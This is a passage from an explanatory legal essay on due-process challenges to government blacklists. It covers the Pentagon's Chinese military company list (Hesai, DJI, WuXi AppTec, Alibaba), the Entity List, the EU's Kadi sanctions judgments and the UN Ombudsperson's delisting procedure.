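Hesai won the right to answer the case against it more than two and a half years after its first listing, but it stayed on the list. As it had in the terrorism cases, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without canceling the 2024 listing. By then the Pentagon had also put Hesai on its June 2026 list. The court did not rule on that listing, though it remarked that the same failure "may already have recurred". It did consider the new listing when choosing the remedy. The new listing arguably weakened the security reasons for leaving the old one in place, but it also made canceling the old one matter less.

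### Why DJI lost on notice

DJI had lost the same constitutional claim four days earlier, in an opinion by the same judge. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) explained that DJI had argued only that stigma broadly precluded it from its trade. Its lawyers mentioned that it could not contract with the Pentagon but did not argue that this was a separate injury, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

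The theory DJI did use is very hard to satisfy. The court compared DJI with a dairy contractor that had won its case in 1980. Almost all of that company's business came from government contracts, and an official finding that it "lacked integrity" had effectively closed it. DJI had lost some large customers, and several states had barred their agencies from using its drones, but it still led the world market. The court held that DJI had lost far too little business to qualify, but did not say what share a company must lose.

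DJI's loss on notice therefore does little to show whether the Pentagon had to give it notice. *Hesai* suggests that DJI might have won if it had made the argument it left out.

### How little evidence was enough

DJI also argued that the Pentagon lacked evidence for its finding that the company was knowingly receiving Chinese government assistance through programs of the military planning apparatus. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the finding needed only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The court does not ask whether the finding is more likely right than wrong.

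The only unclassified evidence for the disputed point was a news article. It reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and described the tax breaks, cash subsidies and other support that such centers enjoy. DJI did not deny the recognition but pointed out that being eligible for a subsidy is different from receiving one.

The court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received benefits through the program. The article described benefits that the centers "enjoy", some of which were tax reductions that any company would probably use, and DJI had a record of obtaining other subsidies. DJI's lawyers stated in their brief that it had never received anything through the program, but Garcia called this a "self-serving assertion" that could not outweigh the article.

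The inference is plausible, but DJI's accounts could have confirmed or refuted it. Judges in these cases generally look only at the record that officials had when they decided, so a company that first sees the article after its listing has usually missed its chance to answer it with tax records. The right to reply in *Hesai* matters even though the standard of proof stays low, because the reply becomes part of the record that the judge reads.

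DJI also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Pentagon had treated it inconsistently. It said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same recognition and also made products with military applications. The court answered that nothing suggested the Pentagon had ever considered those companies and decided not to list them. Officials do not have to investigate every similar firm before they list one.

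### Reasons the Pentagon had blacked out

DJI won its challenge to a different finding, that it "contributes" to China's defense industrial base. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials redacted everything except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the secret version. He relied on other parts of the report and on arguments government lawyers made in court.

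The D.C. Circuit held that he could not do this. Under the *Chenery* principle, a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave. The facts the lawyers picked out might have had nothing to do with what officials wrote in the redacted text. If a judge could supply a plausible reason instead, the Pentagon would never have to show that it had one.

The appeals court sent the case back so that the trial court could examine the classified record, and left it to that court to decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it. The judge may therefore read the secret reasons and rule without disclosing them. DJI would not know enough to reply, but it would still get more review than a company on the Entity List, where judges do not review whether BIS's reasons are adequate.

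### The mistakes in the WuXi AppTec file

WuXi AppTec, which tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, tried to stay off the list by briefing Pentagon officials in August 2024, answering their written questions and meeting them again in November 2025. At the second meeting, officials didn't tell the company that the deputy secretary of defense had already written to Congress recommending its listing. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list that included WuXi and took it down about an hour later. On June 8 the company wrote to dispute the stated reasons. Within hours the Pentagon published the final list, which repeated those reasons word for word.

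WuXi sued three days later. It first saw parts of the internal report behind its listing after it sued. On August 7, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing because all three of the Pentagon's grounds appeared to rest on misread documents.

The main reason for the listing was that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. According to the sources, however, WuXi's shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. Boasberg pointed out that a household that puts 5 percent of its savings into a large company does not own 5 percent of the company.

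According to WuXi, a 5.32 percent stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, but the fund held only about $200,000 of its shares. That is around 0.001 percent of the company, which would have been worth roughly $16 billion by the same figures. The judge did not need to adopt these figures because the mistake was plain from the Pentagon's own sources.

The other grounds concerned medical research. Officials had concluded from a table of drug-study approvals that WuXi received Chinese government approval to run studies with a military hospital and with universities under the defense-science agency. But the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as "third-party" laboratories. The applicants were mostly international drug companies, such as Novo Nordisk in the case of the military hospital. The University of Michigan was also listed as an applicant, and it had a closer connection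 to one of those universities than WuXi did.

Boasberg accepted that review in this field is "extremely deferential", but he objected that officials had never considered the actual facts. He did not find that WuXi was harmless, and he left open whether a tiny shareholding or laboratory work could ever justify a listing. Unlike the article about the company in *DJI*, the fund report about WuXi could not reasonably be read the way the Pentagon read it.

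WuXi had met with the Pentagon and denied military ownership in general terms, but it could not correct a misread percentage that nobody had shown it. If officials had sent it the unclassified report in May, WuXi might have removed the main ground for its listing with one page of arithmetic. Boasberg did not reach WuXi's due process claim, but his opinion is good evidence for the rule the D.C. Circuit announced eleven days later.

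### What WuXi got back

To suspend the listing before a final judgment, WuXi had to show harm that a later victory could not repair. Customers had begun to pause or cancel projects within days, and one supplier suspended shipments. WuXi could not recover the lost income from the government, which is generally immune from such claims, and the customers might not return. A drug company that moves a program to another manufacturer may have to revalidate the process and submit new regulatory filings, so it has little reason to move back. Data center customers can probably switch more easily than drug companies, but a chip buyer that loses its place with a supplier may face a similar problem.

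The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November, three months after the order. The company said the Pentagon did so to comply with the court, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). In its notice, the Pentagon described the removal as "without prejudice to relisting", according to Zhang (2026), in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*. Officials therefore conceded nothing about the evidence. Boasberg had said that they could list WuXi again if they described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the test.

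Even so, the timing may matter a great deal to WuXi, because by December 18, 2026, the White House budget office is due to publish an initial list of biotechnology companies whose products federal agencies may not buy. The office can name only companies that are on the Section 1260H list.

### Alibaba and CXMT

Alibaba and its American subsidiary sued the Pentagon in California on June 23, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), they argue that the listing lacked evidence, that the Pentagon denied them due process and that the statute is unconstitutionally vague. They also challenge a law that bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company.

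The only ruling so far concerns the lobbying law. On October 26, the court ordered the government to stop enforcing it against companies that lobby for Alibaba. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that Washington's largest lobbying firms had already rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients. The judge did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026). The same report notes Alibaba's complaint that it sent the Pentagon written material and received no answer. If that is right, Alibaba's position resembles that of the group in *PMOI*, which could also submit evidence without seeing the file. But a California court does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

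A passage in the WuXi opinion may help Alibaba more than CXMT. Boasberg did not decide whether the statute covers "indirect" affiliation, but he doubted it because the words "directly or indirectly" seem to apply only to ownership and control. The Pentagon's finding about Alibaba and SASAC depends on an indirect affiliation, although its separate finding about the industry ministry does not. CXMT's entry includes a direct affiliation with that ministry, which would still count under Boasberg's reading.

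How far a court can review the evidence against CXMT depends on which list the government uses. CXMT can contest its Section 1260H listing under the Administrative Procedure Act. The ERC has also approved CXMT for the Entity List, and if BIS publishes that decision, a court could not review the evidence in the same way.

### Whether Hesai reaches the Entity List

ECRA's exemption does not stop a listed company from bringing a constitutional claim, so *Hesai* could in principle help companies on the Entity List. A company would have to establish each step that Hesai did, and some steps are easier than others.

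Stigma should be the easiest element to show. BIS announces in the Federal Register that a company acts contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and suppliers and foreign governments respond. Malaysia's advice to data centers to avoid the Megaspeed companies is strong evidence of reputational harm, even though "significant risk" of diversion may be a milder label than "Chinese military company."

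The Entity List is in one way closer to *Constantineau* than Hesai's case was on the loss of a legal right. BIS tells exporters not to supply a named company without a license, much as the police chief in *Constantineau* told shops not to sell to a named woman. The Supreme Court treated that ban as the loss of the buyer's right even though it bound the sellers. That is one answer if the government objects, as it might, that the license requirement binds the seller and takes nothing from the buyer.

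A better objection is that a foreign company may have no protected interest in receiving American exports. The woman in *Constantineau* lost a freedom that other residents had. But the United States can bar everyone in a country from buying a particular chip, and since November 2026 every buyer of advanced chips in Singapore has needed a license unless an exception applies. For advanced chips, then, a listed buyer there has lost little that other buyers have by right. BIS also still accepts license applications for listed companies, whereas Hesai was barred from consideration for contracts.

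The objection isn't conclusive, because no one has a right to a government contract either, and the court protected only the chance to compete for one on equal terms. A listed company loses its equal chance of a license if BIS applies a presumption of denial to it but not to other companies in Singapore. It also loses the ability, which those companies keep, to buy ordinary American software and office equipment without a license. Few companies would sue over office equipment, but under *Hesai*, the lost right doesn't have to be the one the company cares about most.

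A company that only rents out American chips could also try the theory that failed for DJI. A listing might put such a company out of business, as the finding about integrity did to the dairy contractor. The government would answer that the license requirement caused the damage, rather than the stigma, and a court would have to separate the two. The company's best evidence would be the losses caused by suppliers and landlords going further than the law requires.

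If a company proved a protected interest, BIS would still argue that it cannot give warning before a listing. This argument is stronger for chips than it was for Hesai. Servers, like the yacht, can be moved quickly, even overnight, and a warning would give a front company a strong reason to move them if it did not already know that officials had found it. For Megaspeed the argument would have been weak by November 2026, because agents had visited its premises seventeen months earlier. Under *NCRI*, BIS would have to explain the danger of giving warning in each case. Even if it succeeded, it would be justified only in postponing the company's reply, not in refusing to hear it.

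### A Singapore company with no American presence

The hardest question is whether a foreign corporation has the same due process rights as an American one, and the court in *Hesai* did not address it. The court wrote only that corporations are "persons" under the Due Process Clause. The question may not have seemed pressing, because a company has to operate in the United States to be on the Section 1260H list. WuXi, for example, has six American facilities with about 450 employees. The Entity List has no such requirement, and many companies on it have never had an American office.

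In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), often called *AOSI*, the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution. It relied on the broader principle that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. The Court held that the organizations' affiliation with American ones did not give them those rights, because they were legally separate. The case concerned speech, but the principle is broad enough to cover due process.

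Suppose a Singapore company rents out computing power from its own data center. It buys Nvidia chips through a local dealer and has no office, staff, property or customers in the United States. BIS confuses one of the company's shareholders with a Chinese military supplier and lists the company for a "significant risk" of diversion, and suppliers then stop answering the company's calls.

The company sues in Washington and asks for the unclassified evidence. It can show stigma. It can also reasonably argue that it lost a legal right, since its competitors can still buy American software freely, and it has a fairly good argument that the listing is destroying its business. But the government will cite *AOSI* and argue that the company has no due process rights. The court would probably agree and dismiss the constitutional claim without considering whether BIS had identified the right shareholder.

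Buying American products through a foreign dealer gives the company only a thin connection to the United States, though it could make a respectable fairness argument that it depends on American chips and an American agency is harming it. Setting up an American subsidiary would not solve the problem, because under *AOSI* a separate company in Singapore could not claim the subsidiary's own rights. Apex would face the same difficulty if it tried to rely on Alibaba's American subsidiary.

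But if the company itself leased an office in California, employed engineers there and kept servers in Oregon, it would have a serious claim to the notice and chance to reply that Hesai won. BIS's mistake about the shareholder and the documents that could correct it would be the same. If the claim succeeded, the court would probably leave the listing in place while BIS considered the reply, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai.

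## The Kadi cases and review by the European courts

Courts in the European Union check the evidence behind a sanctions listing, even if the listed person is a foreigner who lives abroad. They worked out how to do this in cases about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze from 2001 to 2012. Kadi won in 2008, 2010 and 2013, but none of those judgments unfroze his assets.

### The first challenge

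On October 12, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury designated Kadi a terrorist. The United States then asked the UN Security Council's sanctions committee to list him as an associate of Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaeda, and the committee did so on October 17. UN members must freeze the assets of everyone on that list. The EU added Kadi to its own list on October 19. It copied names from the UN list automatically, without examining any evidence.

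Kadi had large business interests in the EU and denied ever supporting terrorism. He wrote to the UN committee, which replied that it did not accept submissions from individuals. He also asked the Saudi foreign ministry for help. In December 2001 he sued the EU. He accepted that the EU could not have warned him before freezing his money, but argued that it had to let him answer the evidence afterwards.

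The Court of First Instance ruled against Kadi in *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005). It reasoned that the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and that the EU had no discretion to change the committee's list, so annulling the EU's measure would mean indirectly judging the Security Council. The court checked only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law so basic that even the UN may not override them, and found none. Much like Changji Esquel in Washington, Kadi faced a court that would act only on an extreme violation.

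### The 2008 judgment

The European Court of Justice (2008), the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on September 3, 2008. It held that EU courts must ensure "in principle the full review" of every EU measure for compliance with fundamental rights, including measures that carry out UN decisions. The court reviewed the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution behind it. According to its press release, *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008), a ruling against the regulation did not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

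The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the UN's own procedure for removing names gave Kadi enough protection. The court disagreed because every member of the UN committee could veto a removal, the listed person could not take part, and the committee did not have to disclose its evidence or explain a refusal. The ERC accepts petitions from companies, but its removal procedure otherwise has similar weaknesses.

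The court required less notice than American judges required of the Pentagon in *Hesai*. It held that the EU never has to warn someone before a first listing, because a freeze depends on surprise. But the EU must give its reasons when it lists the person or "as swiftly as possible" afterwards, so that the person can decide whether to sue and a judge can review the decision. Security may justify withholding some evidence, but the listing is still subject to review. The EU had never given Kadi or the court any evidence.

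The court also found that freezing Kadi's assets had unjustifiably restricted his property rights. It accepted that freezing the assets of suspected terrorists could be justified in principle, and noted that national authorities could release money for food, rent and medical care. But the freeze covered everything else and had lasted almost seven years, and Kadi had never had a chance to put his case to the authorities.

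The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation that had also sued, but kept its effects in place for up to three months. If the freeze had ended immediately, Kadi and the foundation could have moved their money before the EU corrected its procedure. The court also had not decided whether the accusations were true, so the listings might still prove justified.

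### Relisting on a summary of reasons

On October 21, 2008, the UN committee released a short summary of its reasons for listing Kadi. The Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until November 10 to reply. He sent documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him, and asked to see the evidence behind the summary. The Commission had none, because the UN committee had given it only the summary. The Commission relisted him anyway, in a new regulation that entered into force on December 3, exactly three months after the judgment.

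Kadi sued again and won. The court that had rejected his first case, by then renamed the General Court, held that the Commission had respected his rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense" (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds*, 2010). When the General Court annuls an EU regulation, the regulation stays in force until the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The Commission, the Council (which represents the member governments) and the United Kingdom all appealed, so the freeze continued.

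Kadi got off the UN's Al-Qaeda list by another route, applying to the Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal. The Security Council's sanctions committee removed him on October 5, 2012, after considering the Ombudsperson's report (United Nations, *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi*, 2012). The committee's chairman said the Ombudsperson had recommended the removal (Washington Examiner, *UN removes Saudi businessman from blacklist*, 2012). The EU removed him the same year. Britain had taken him off its own list in 2008, and the US Treasury removed him from its list after thirteen years, according to his lawyers (Carter-Ruck, *US Treasury delists Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi after 13 years*).

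The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on July 18, 2013, nine months after the UN had removed Kadi from its list. In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the court explained that an annulment can matter even without money at stake, because the law then treats the listing as if it had never existed, which may help to restore the person's reputation.

### The governments' case for lighter review

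Thirteen other member states supported the appeals. The Council wanted the court to abandon its 2008 position and treat the regulation as completely immune from review. It argued that the Security Council has primary responsibility for deciding what peace and security require, and that European judges were substituting EU institutions for the Security Council. A member state could also face conflicting obligations if the UN required it to freeze someone's money and an EU court annulled the freeze.

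The Commission, the Council and the UK also argued that if the court rejected immunity from review, its review should be limited. Courts usually correct only manifest errors when officials make complex assessments under broad discretion, and the three wanted the same restraint here. They called the freeze a temporary precaution against future threats, unlike a criminal penalty for a proven act. The same argument is the main defense of the Entity List.

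The governments also objected on practical grounds that the EU could not disclose evidence it had never received, because UN members had given that evidence to the committee, generally in confidence. They argued that disclosure might help other people evade sanctions, and that UN procedure had improved since 2008, particularly through the creation of the Ombudsperson. Kadi replied that the Commission had not even tried to get a fuller statement from the UN, and that a freeze lasting so many years had become a punishment.

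The court refused to grant immunity because nothing had changed to justify abandoning its earlier ruling. It also rejected review limited to manifest error. It reasoned that a freeze, even if preventive, seriously disrupts a person's life and exposes them to public suspicion. The improved UN procedure did not amount to protection by a court.

The governments lost because none of the allegations could support the listing, but the court agreed with them on two points. It held that the Commission had not violated Kadi's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence it did not have, and that the General Court should have examined each allegation separately instead of dismissing the summary as vague.

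### What the authority has to prove

The 2013 test places duties on the listing authority before the case reaches a judge. The authority must give the person the evidence it has and relies on, which in a UN case means at least the summary of reasons. It must let the person respond, and must do so before deciding whether to renew a listing. It must then examine the response "carefully and impartially", and ask the UN for more information if needed. Its published reasons must be individual, specific and concrete, but it need not answer every point the person makes.

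If the person sues, the judge checks whether the authority followed these steps and then reviews the facts. The listing must have a "sufficiently solid factual basis", so the judge has to verify the allegations and may not simply ask whether they would justify a listing if true. The authority has the burden of proof, so the person does not have to disprove the allegations. The authority need not produce its whole file, but the material it produces must support its reasons.

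The court accepted that a listing may rest on suspicion if the authority can show in court that the suspicion is justified. It did not express this standard as a probability. On paper, the standard may be no stricter than the "reasonable cause" test for the Entity List. The main difference is that a European judge checks whether the suspicion has a factual basis.

A listing survives if at least one of the reasons given for it is specific, proven and serious enough on its own, even if all the others turn out to be false. The court justified this rule by the preventive purpose of the measures. The rule is sensible for stopping a real threat, but it means that officials risk little by adding weak allegations, which can still damage the person's reputation.

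The judge may ask the authority for any relevant evidence, including secret evidence. What happens next depends on how the authority responds:

- If it produces nothing, the judge decides on the available material, such as the summary, the person's answer and the authority's reply, and disregards any reason that this material cannot support.
- If it shows evidence to the judge but wants to keep it from the person, the judge decides whether secrecy is justified. If it isn't, the authority must either disclose the evidence or do without it.
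- If secrecy is justified, the judge may rely on the evidence, perhaps after the person has received a summary of it. But the judge must consider whether it deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

Under this test, an authority can therefore withhold secret information, but the court may then annul the listing. BIS does not run this risk when it withholds information about Entity List listings.

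### Why the allegations against Kadi failed

The court found only one allegation too vague to consider, the claim in the UN summary that several of Kadi's companies in Albania had passed money to extremists or employed them. The summary did not name the companies or the extremists, or give dates. The paragraph that BIS published about Sophgo and the other companies in January 2025 might fail for the same reason.

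The allegation about a bank was specific enough, but no evidence supported it. Kadi had been a major shareholder in Depositna Banka in Sarajevo, and according to the summary, planning sessions for an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have taken place" at the bank. The court did not object to the word "may", since a listing can rest on suspicion.

Kadi answered that he had invested in the bank for commercial reasons, because he expected Bosnia to rebuild after the 1995 peace agreement. He cited reports by international auditors and by an analyst working for a Swiss magistrate, none of which suggested that the bank had funded or supported terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him, as they surely would have if they had suspected a plot at a bank he partly owned. The Commission replied that the claim about planning sessions partly corroborated its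 view that he had used his position for more than ordinary business. But it produced no evidence that any such session had taken place, so the court rejected the allegation.

The allegation about Kadi's hiring of Shafiq Al-Ayadi failed mainly because it was old. Kadi had hired him in 1992 to run the European offices of his charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan in the 1980s. According to the summary, Al-Ayadi was working under agreements with bin Laden at the time he was hired.

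Kadi admitted hiring Al-Ayadi but said that the charity's only aim in Europe was to help refugees from the Balkan wars. He knew Julaidan from a project that trained refugees for work and said that in 1992 he had no reason to suspect either man. The UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The Commission replied that all three had belonged to one network and that it did not matter what Kadi had known about Al-Ayadi's links to a Tunisian Islamist group.

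The court thought that this material might have been enough to list Kadi in 2002, but that it could not justify keeping him on the list in 2008, sixteen years after the hiring, without further evidence. Under EU law, then, even true evidence can become too old to justify a listing. A chip company would benefit from a similar rule. Speedmatrix's pledge of computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 might justify listing Apex in 2026, but on its own it would be a poor reason to keep Apex listed in 2040.

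### Annulment and relisting in recent cases

After a court annuls a listing, the Council can list the same person again on better evidence, and the person has to bring a new case to challenge it. This is reasonable, since a threat may be real even if it was badly documented. The danger is that the Council will relist someone on much the same evidence, and the person will have to sue again.

The EU listed Dmitry Pumpyansky, a Russian steel pipe magnate, in March 2022, the General Court annulled the listing in June 2024, and the Council reimposed sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Court Annuls Sanctions on Russian Billionaire Dmitry Pumpyansky* (2025). The court annulled them again in September 2025, holding that the "mere fact" that he had held executive positions a year before the decisions was not enough to show support for the Russian government (Euronews, 2025). His lawyers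 counted three annulments and warned that another listing on essentially the same record would raise serious concerns about the rule of law.

A listing that depends on someone else's listing can be annulled if the other listing was flawed. In October 2025 the General Court annulled the sanctions on Pumpyansky's wife because the Council had wrongly classified him as a leading businessperson, according to Solicitors Journal's *Pumpyanskaya v Council*. The court didn't need to examine her finances.

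In May 2026, Mikhail Gutseriev, a Russian businessman whom the EU had listed over his links to the government of Belarus, won a court challenge for the second time. Blackstone Chambers (2026), his barristers' chambers, reports that the court found the Council had made "an error of assessment" in deciding that he could still be regarded as benefiting from and supporting that government. But the judgment concerned his February 2025 listing, and the Council had already relisted him on the same basis in February 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026).

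The Council often wins too. The General Court dismissed Roman Abramovich's challenges in 2023 and 2025, and in September 2026 it dismissed his challenge to two later extensions of his listing, which the Council had adopted after receiving his observations (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In December 2025 the General Court rejected a challenge by the Syrian businessman Amer Foz to his relistings in 2024 and 2025 (Global Sanctions, *EU Court rejects Amer Foz's applications to annul his 2024 and 2025*, 2025).

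The Council also successfully defended its listing of Positive Group, a Russian cybersecurity company. The EU may list technology companies that hold certain licenses administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and Positive Group held one, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Council can prove that a company holds a license much more easily than it can prove that the company supports a government. But this criterion may also cover companies that have done nothing harmful with their licenses.

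European courts can be more lenient about procedure than American ones. In a 2025 case covered by eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the General Court found that the Council had breached a procedural requirement when it listed a businessperson, but upheld the listing because it was not persuaded that the breach had altered the outcome. The D.C. Circuit refused to make that kind of guess in *Hesai*.

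### Frozen assets and refused chips

The freeze stopped Kadi from using his money in the EU, but a company on the Entity List keeps its property, so the property part of the Kadi judgments does not directly apply to chip listings. The court also cited the disruption of Kadi's working and family life as a reason for close review, and a company has no family life. A government could reasonably argue that refusing future sales requires less review than freezing everything a person owns.

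The rights to reasons and to a court's review depend less on the freeze, because the court also based them on how a listing singles someone out and exposes that person to suspicion. A chip listing does the same to a company. The General Court already hears cases about the EU's own export restrictions on named companies. In *Euro Asia Cargo Private Ltd v Council of the European Union* (2026), for example, the issues included the right to be heard, the statement of reasons, errors of assessment and the freedom to conduct a business.

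Kadi's assets also gave him a clear connection to the EU, whereas many foreign chip buyers own nothing in the United States. But the Court of Justice did not make his rights depend on European citizenship or residence.

The argument for listing without warning also differs. A warning could have let Kadi transfer his money out of the EU before the freeze. An export listing does not freeze assets, so a warned company could only stock up or hide chips it had already diverted. The country rule already makes it harder to stock up on advanced chips in Singapore or Malaysia.

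If a court wrongly ended a listing, suppliers might ship chips before the government could restore it. Delaying the annulment reduces this risk by giving officials a fixed time to produce better evidence before sales can resume.

The Commission's strongest defence was that it had never received the evidence. BIS could rarely use that defence, because its own officials investigate companies, as they did Megaspeed. Malaysia's position is closer to the EU's in 2001, because its trade ministry acted against the seven companies based on the American listing. EU law does not bind Malaysia, but if a company challenged the ministry's advice and Malaysian courts followed the 2013 test, the ministry would have to obtain evidence from Washington or withdraw the advice.

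## The UN Ombudsperson and removal by independent recommendation

The UN committee that would not hear from Yassin Kadi in 2001 removed him from its terrorism sanctions list in 2012, after the Ombudsperson examined his case. Between those years, the Security Council changed who could request removal, who studied the evidence, and how many governments it took to keep a name on the list.

### When every member had to agree

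The Security Council created the committee in 1999 through resolution 1267, at first to enforce sanctions on the Taliban. Its list later covered Al-Qaeda and then the Islamic State. All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on the committee, which decides by consensus. Any one of them could therefore block a removal, and the government that had proposed the listing was often a member.

At first, a listed person needed a government to raise their case, which is why Kadi turned to the Saudi foreign ministry. In December 2006, resolution 1730 set up the Focal Point, an office in the UN secretariat to which listed people could write directly. The Focal Point forwarded each request to the government behind the listing and to the governments of the person's citizenship and residence. If no government recommended removal, the request failed. The Focal Point did not investigate cases or give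 opinions on them. It handled 25 requests about the Al-Qaeda and Taliban list (United Nations, 2024).

The consensus rule was harder on petitioners than the ERC's unanimity rule because many more members had to agree. If each of the fifteen governments had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a removal, all of them would have accepted it only 46 percent of the time.

### The Ombudsperson and the reversed consensus rule

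Resolution 1904 created the Office of the Ombudsperson on December 17, 2009. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge who had served on the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, was the first to hold the post. Reinl's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list* reports that the list then held about 500 people, groups and companies, and that critics had complained for years that it ignored basic principles of fairness. A listed person could now start a case by email.

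At first, Prost could only gather information and set out the arguments for the committee, and removal still needed every member's agreement. In June 2011, resolution 1989 allowed the Ombudsperson to recommend whether to keep or remove a name. Under the new rules, a recommendation to keep the name leaves the sanctions in place. A recommendation to remove it ends the sanctions 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them.

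This is known as reverse consensus. A person now stays on the list only if all fifteen governments agree, whereas previously one government could block a removal that the other fourteen supported. The same rule applies when the government that proposed a listing asks for its removal, so that government no longer has to persuade every other member.

If the committee's members do not all agree to keep a name that the Ombudsperson has recommended removing, any member can have the question referred to the full Security Council, which has 60 days to decide. The sanctions continue in the meantime. The Council has the same fifteen members as the committee, but its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In theory, the United States or China could ask for a referral and veto the removal.

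As of 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the Office's website. A government that wanted to keep a listing in place would have to reject the findings of someone who had studied the evidence, in front of other governments that had read the same report. At the ERC, a department can block a removal without having to answer an independent report.

### How a case proceeds

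A petition must explain why the listing was wrong or is no longer justified. Anyone whose earlier petition failed must include new information in the next one. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, returned one repeat petition in the winter of 2024–25 because it contained no new information.

Once the Ombudsperson accepts a petition and sends it to the committee, a four-month information-gathering period begins, which the Ombudsperson can extend by two months. The Ombudsperson requests facts and, where possible, supporting documents from the committee's members, the government that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home government and any other relevant state. The Ombudsperson also does independent research and consults the Monitoring Team, a group of experts who assist the committee.

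The next stage, called dialogue, lasts two months and can also be extended by two more. The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, usually in person, before forming a recommendation. In two recent cases, Malanjum traveled to the petitioner's country, met the authorities there and then interviewed the petitioner or the petitioner's lawyer. In another case, it was too dangerous to contact the petitioner directly, so Malanjum spoke to a relative and a lawyer.

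The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report that sets out the information, analyzes it and ends with the recommendation. The UN translates the report into its six official languages, and the Ombudsperson presents it to the committee. Governments outside the committee that supplied information now receive the report too. They can attend the presentation and make a statement, but they leave before the committee deliberates.

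After the decision, the petitioner gets a formal notice with a redacted copy of the report. This is far more than the ERC has to give a company.

Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil*, the Office's 28th report, gave the dates of the latest cases. Three of them had reached a decision:

| Case | Sent to the committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Outcome |
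|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | September 21, 2023 | July 20, 2024 | October 7, 2024 | Refused October 7, 2024 |
| 109 | December 28, 2023 | October 28, 2024 | December 23, 2024 | Removed February 21, 2025 |
| 111 | February 12, 2024 | December 12, 2024 | March 7, 2025 | Refused March 7, 2025 |

One refusal took about twelve and a half months and the other about thirteen, while the removal took almost fourteen. In each case the Ombudsperson used the full ten months available for information gathering and dialogue. The committee refused each petition on the day it heard the report. The removal came exactly 60 days after the committee heard the report, which is consistent with the reversed consensus rule if nobody tried to stop it.

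The process can take more than a year, which is a long time for someone who should not be on the list. Like the ERC's 30-day limit, the Ombudsperson's deadlines don't cover the whole wait, because they start to run only when the petition goes to the committee. Malanjum reported that slow translation was delaying decisions on whether to accept petitions. Once the petition has gone to the committee, however, the petitioner knows which stage the case has reached and when that stage should end.

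### Whether the listing is justified today

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. Under this test, which Prost adopted early on, the information as a whole has to be reliable enough to justify freezing someone's money and stopping them from traveling. She did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the sanctions are meant to prevent terrorism rather than punish a crime.

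The Ombudsperson applies the test to all the information available at the time of the review, including facts that governments did not know when they listed the person. The Ombudsperson does not have to decide whether the original listing was a mistake, so a petitioner can succeed without a government having to admit an error.

A person who once worked with Al-Qaeda can also get off the list by showing that the connection is over. Suppose a man raised money for the group in 2003, served a prison sentence and has lived openly since. He could admit the fundraising and explain when and why he stopped. The Ombudsperson would check that account against what the police and intelligence services know about his recent contacts, and might talk to people who know him. A government that wanted to keep him on the list would need more than evidence of the fundraising he has already admitted.

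Petitioners can easily make false claims of reform, and the interview is one of the main protections against them. Malanjum considered in-person meetings essential for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind, and in one case also planned to question a character witness. Sincerity is still difficult to judge, and a well-rehearsed petitioner may do better than an honest one who interviews badly.

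The petitioner in case 109 was Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman whom French courts had convicted for his part in a violent gang of Islamist robbers in the 1990s. The Ombudsperson's reasons are confidential. One plausible explanation for the removal is that Dumont had changed since then, and mistaken identity is unlikely.

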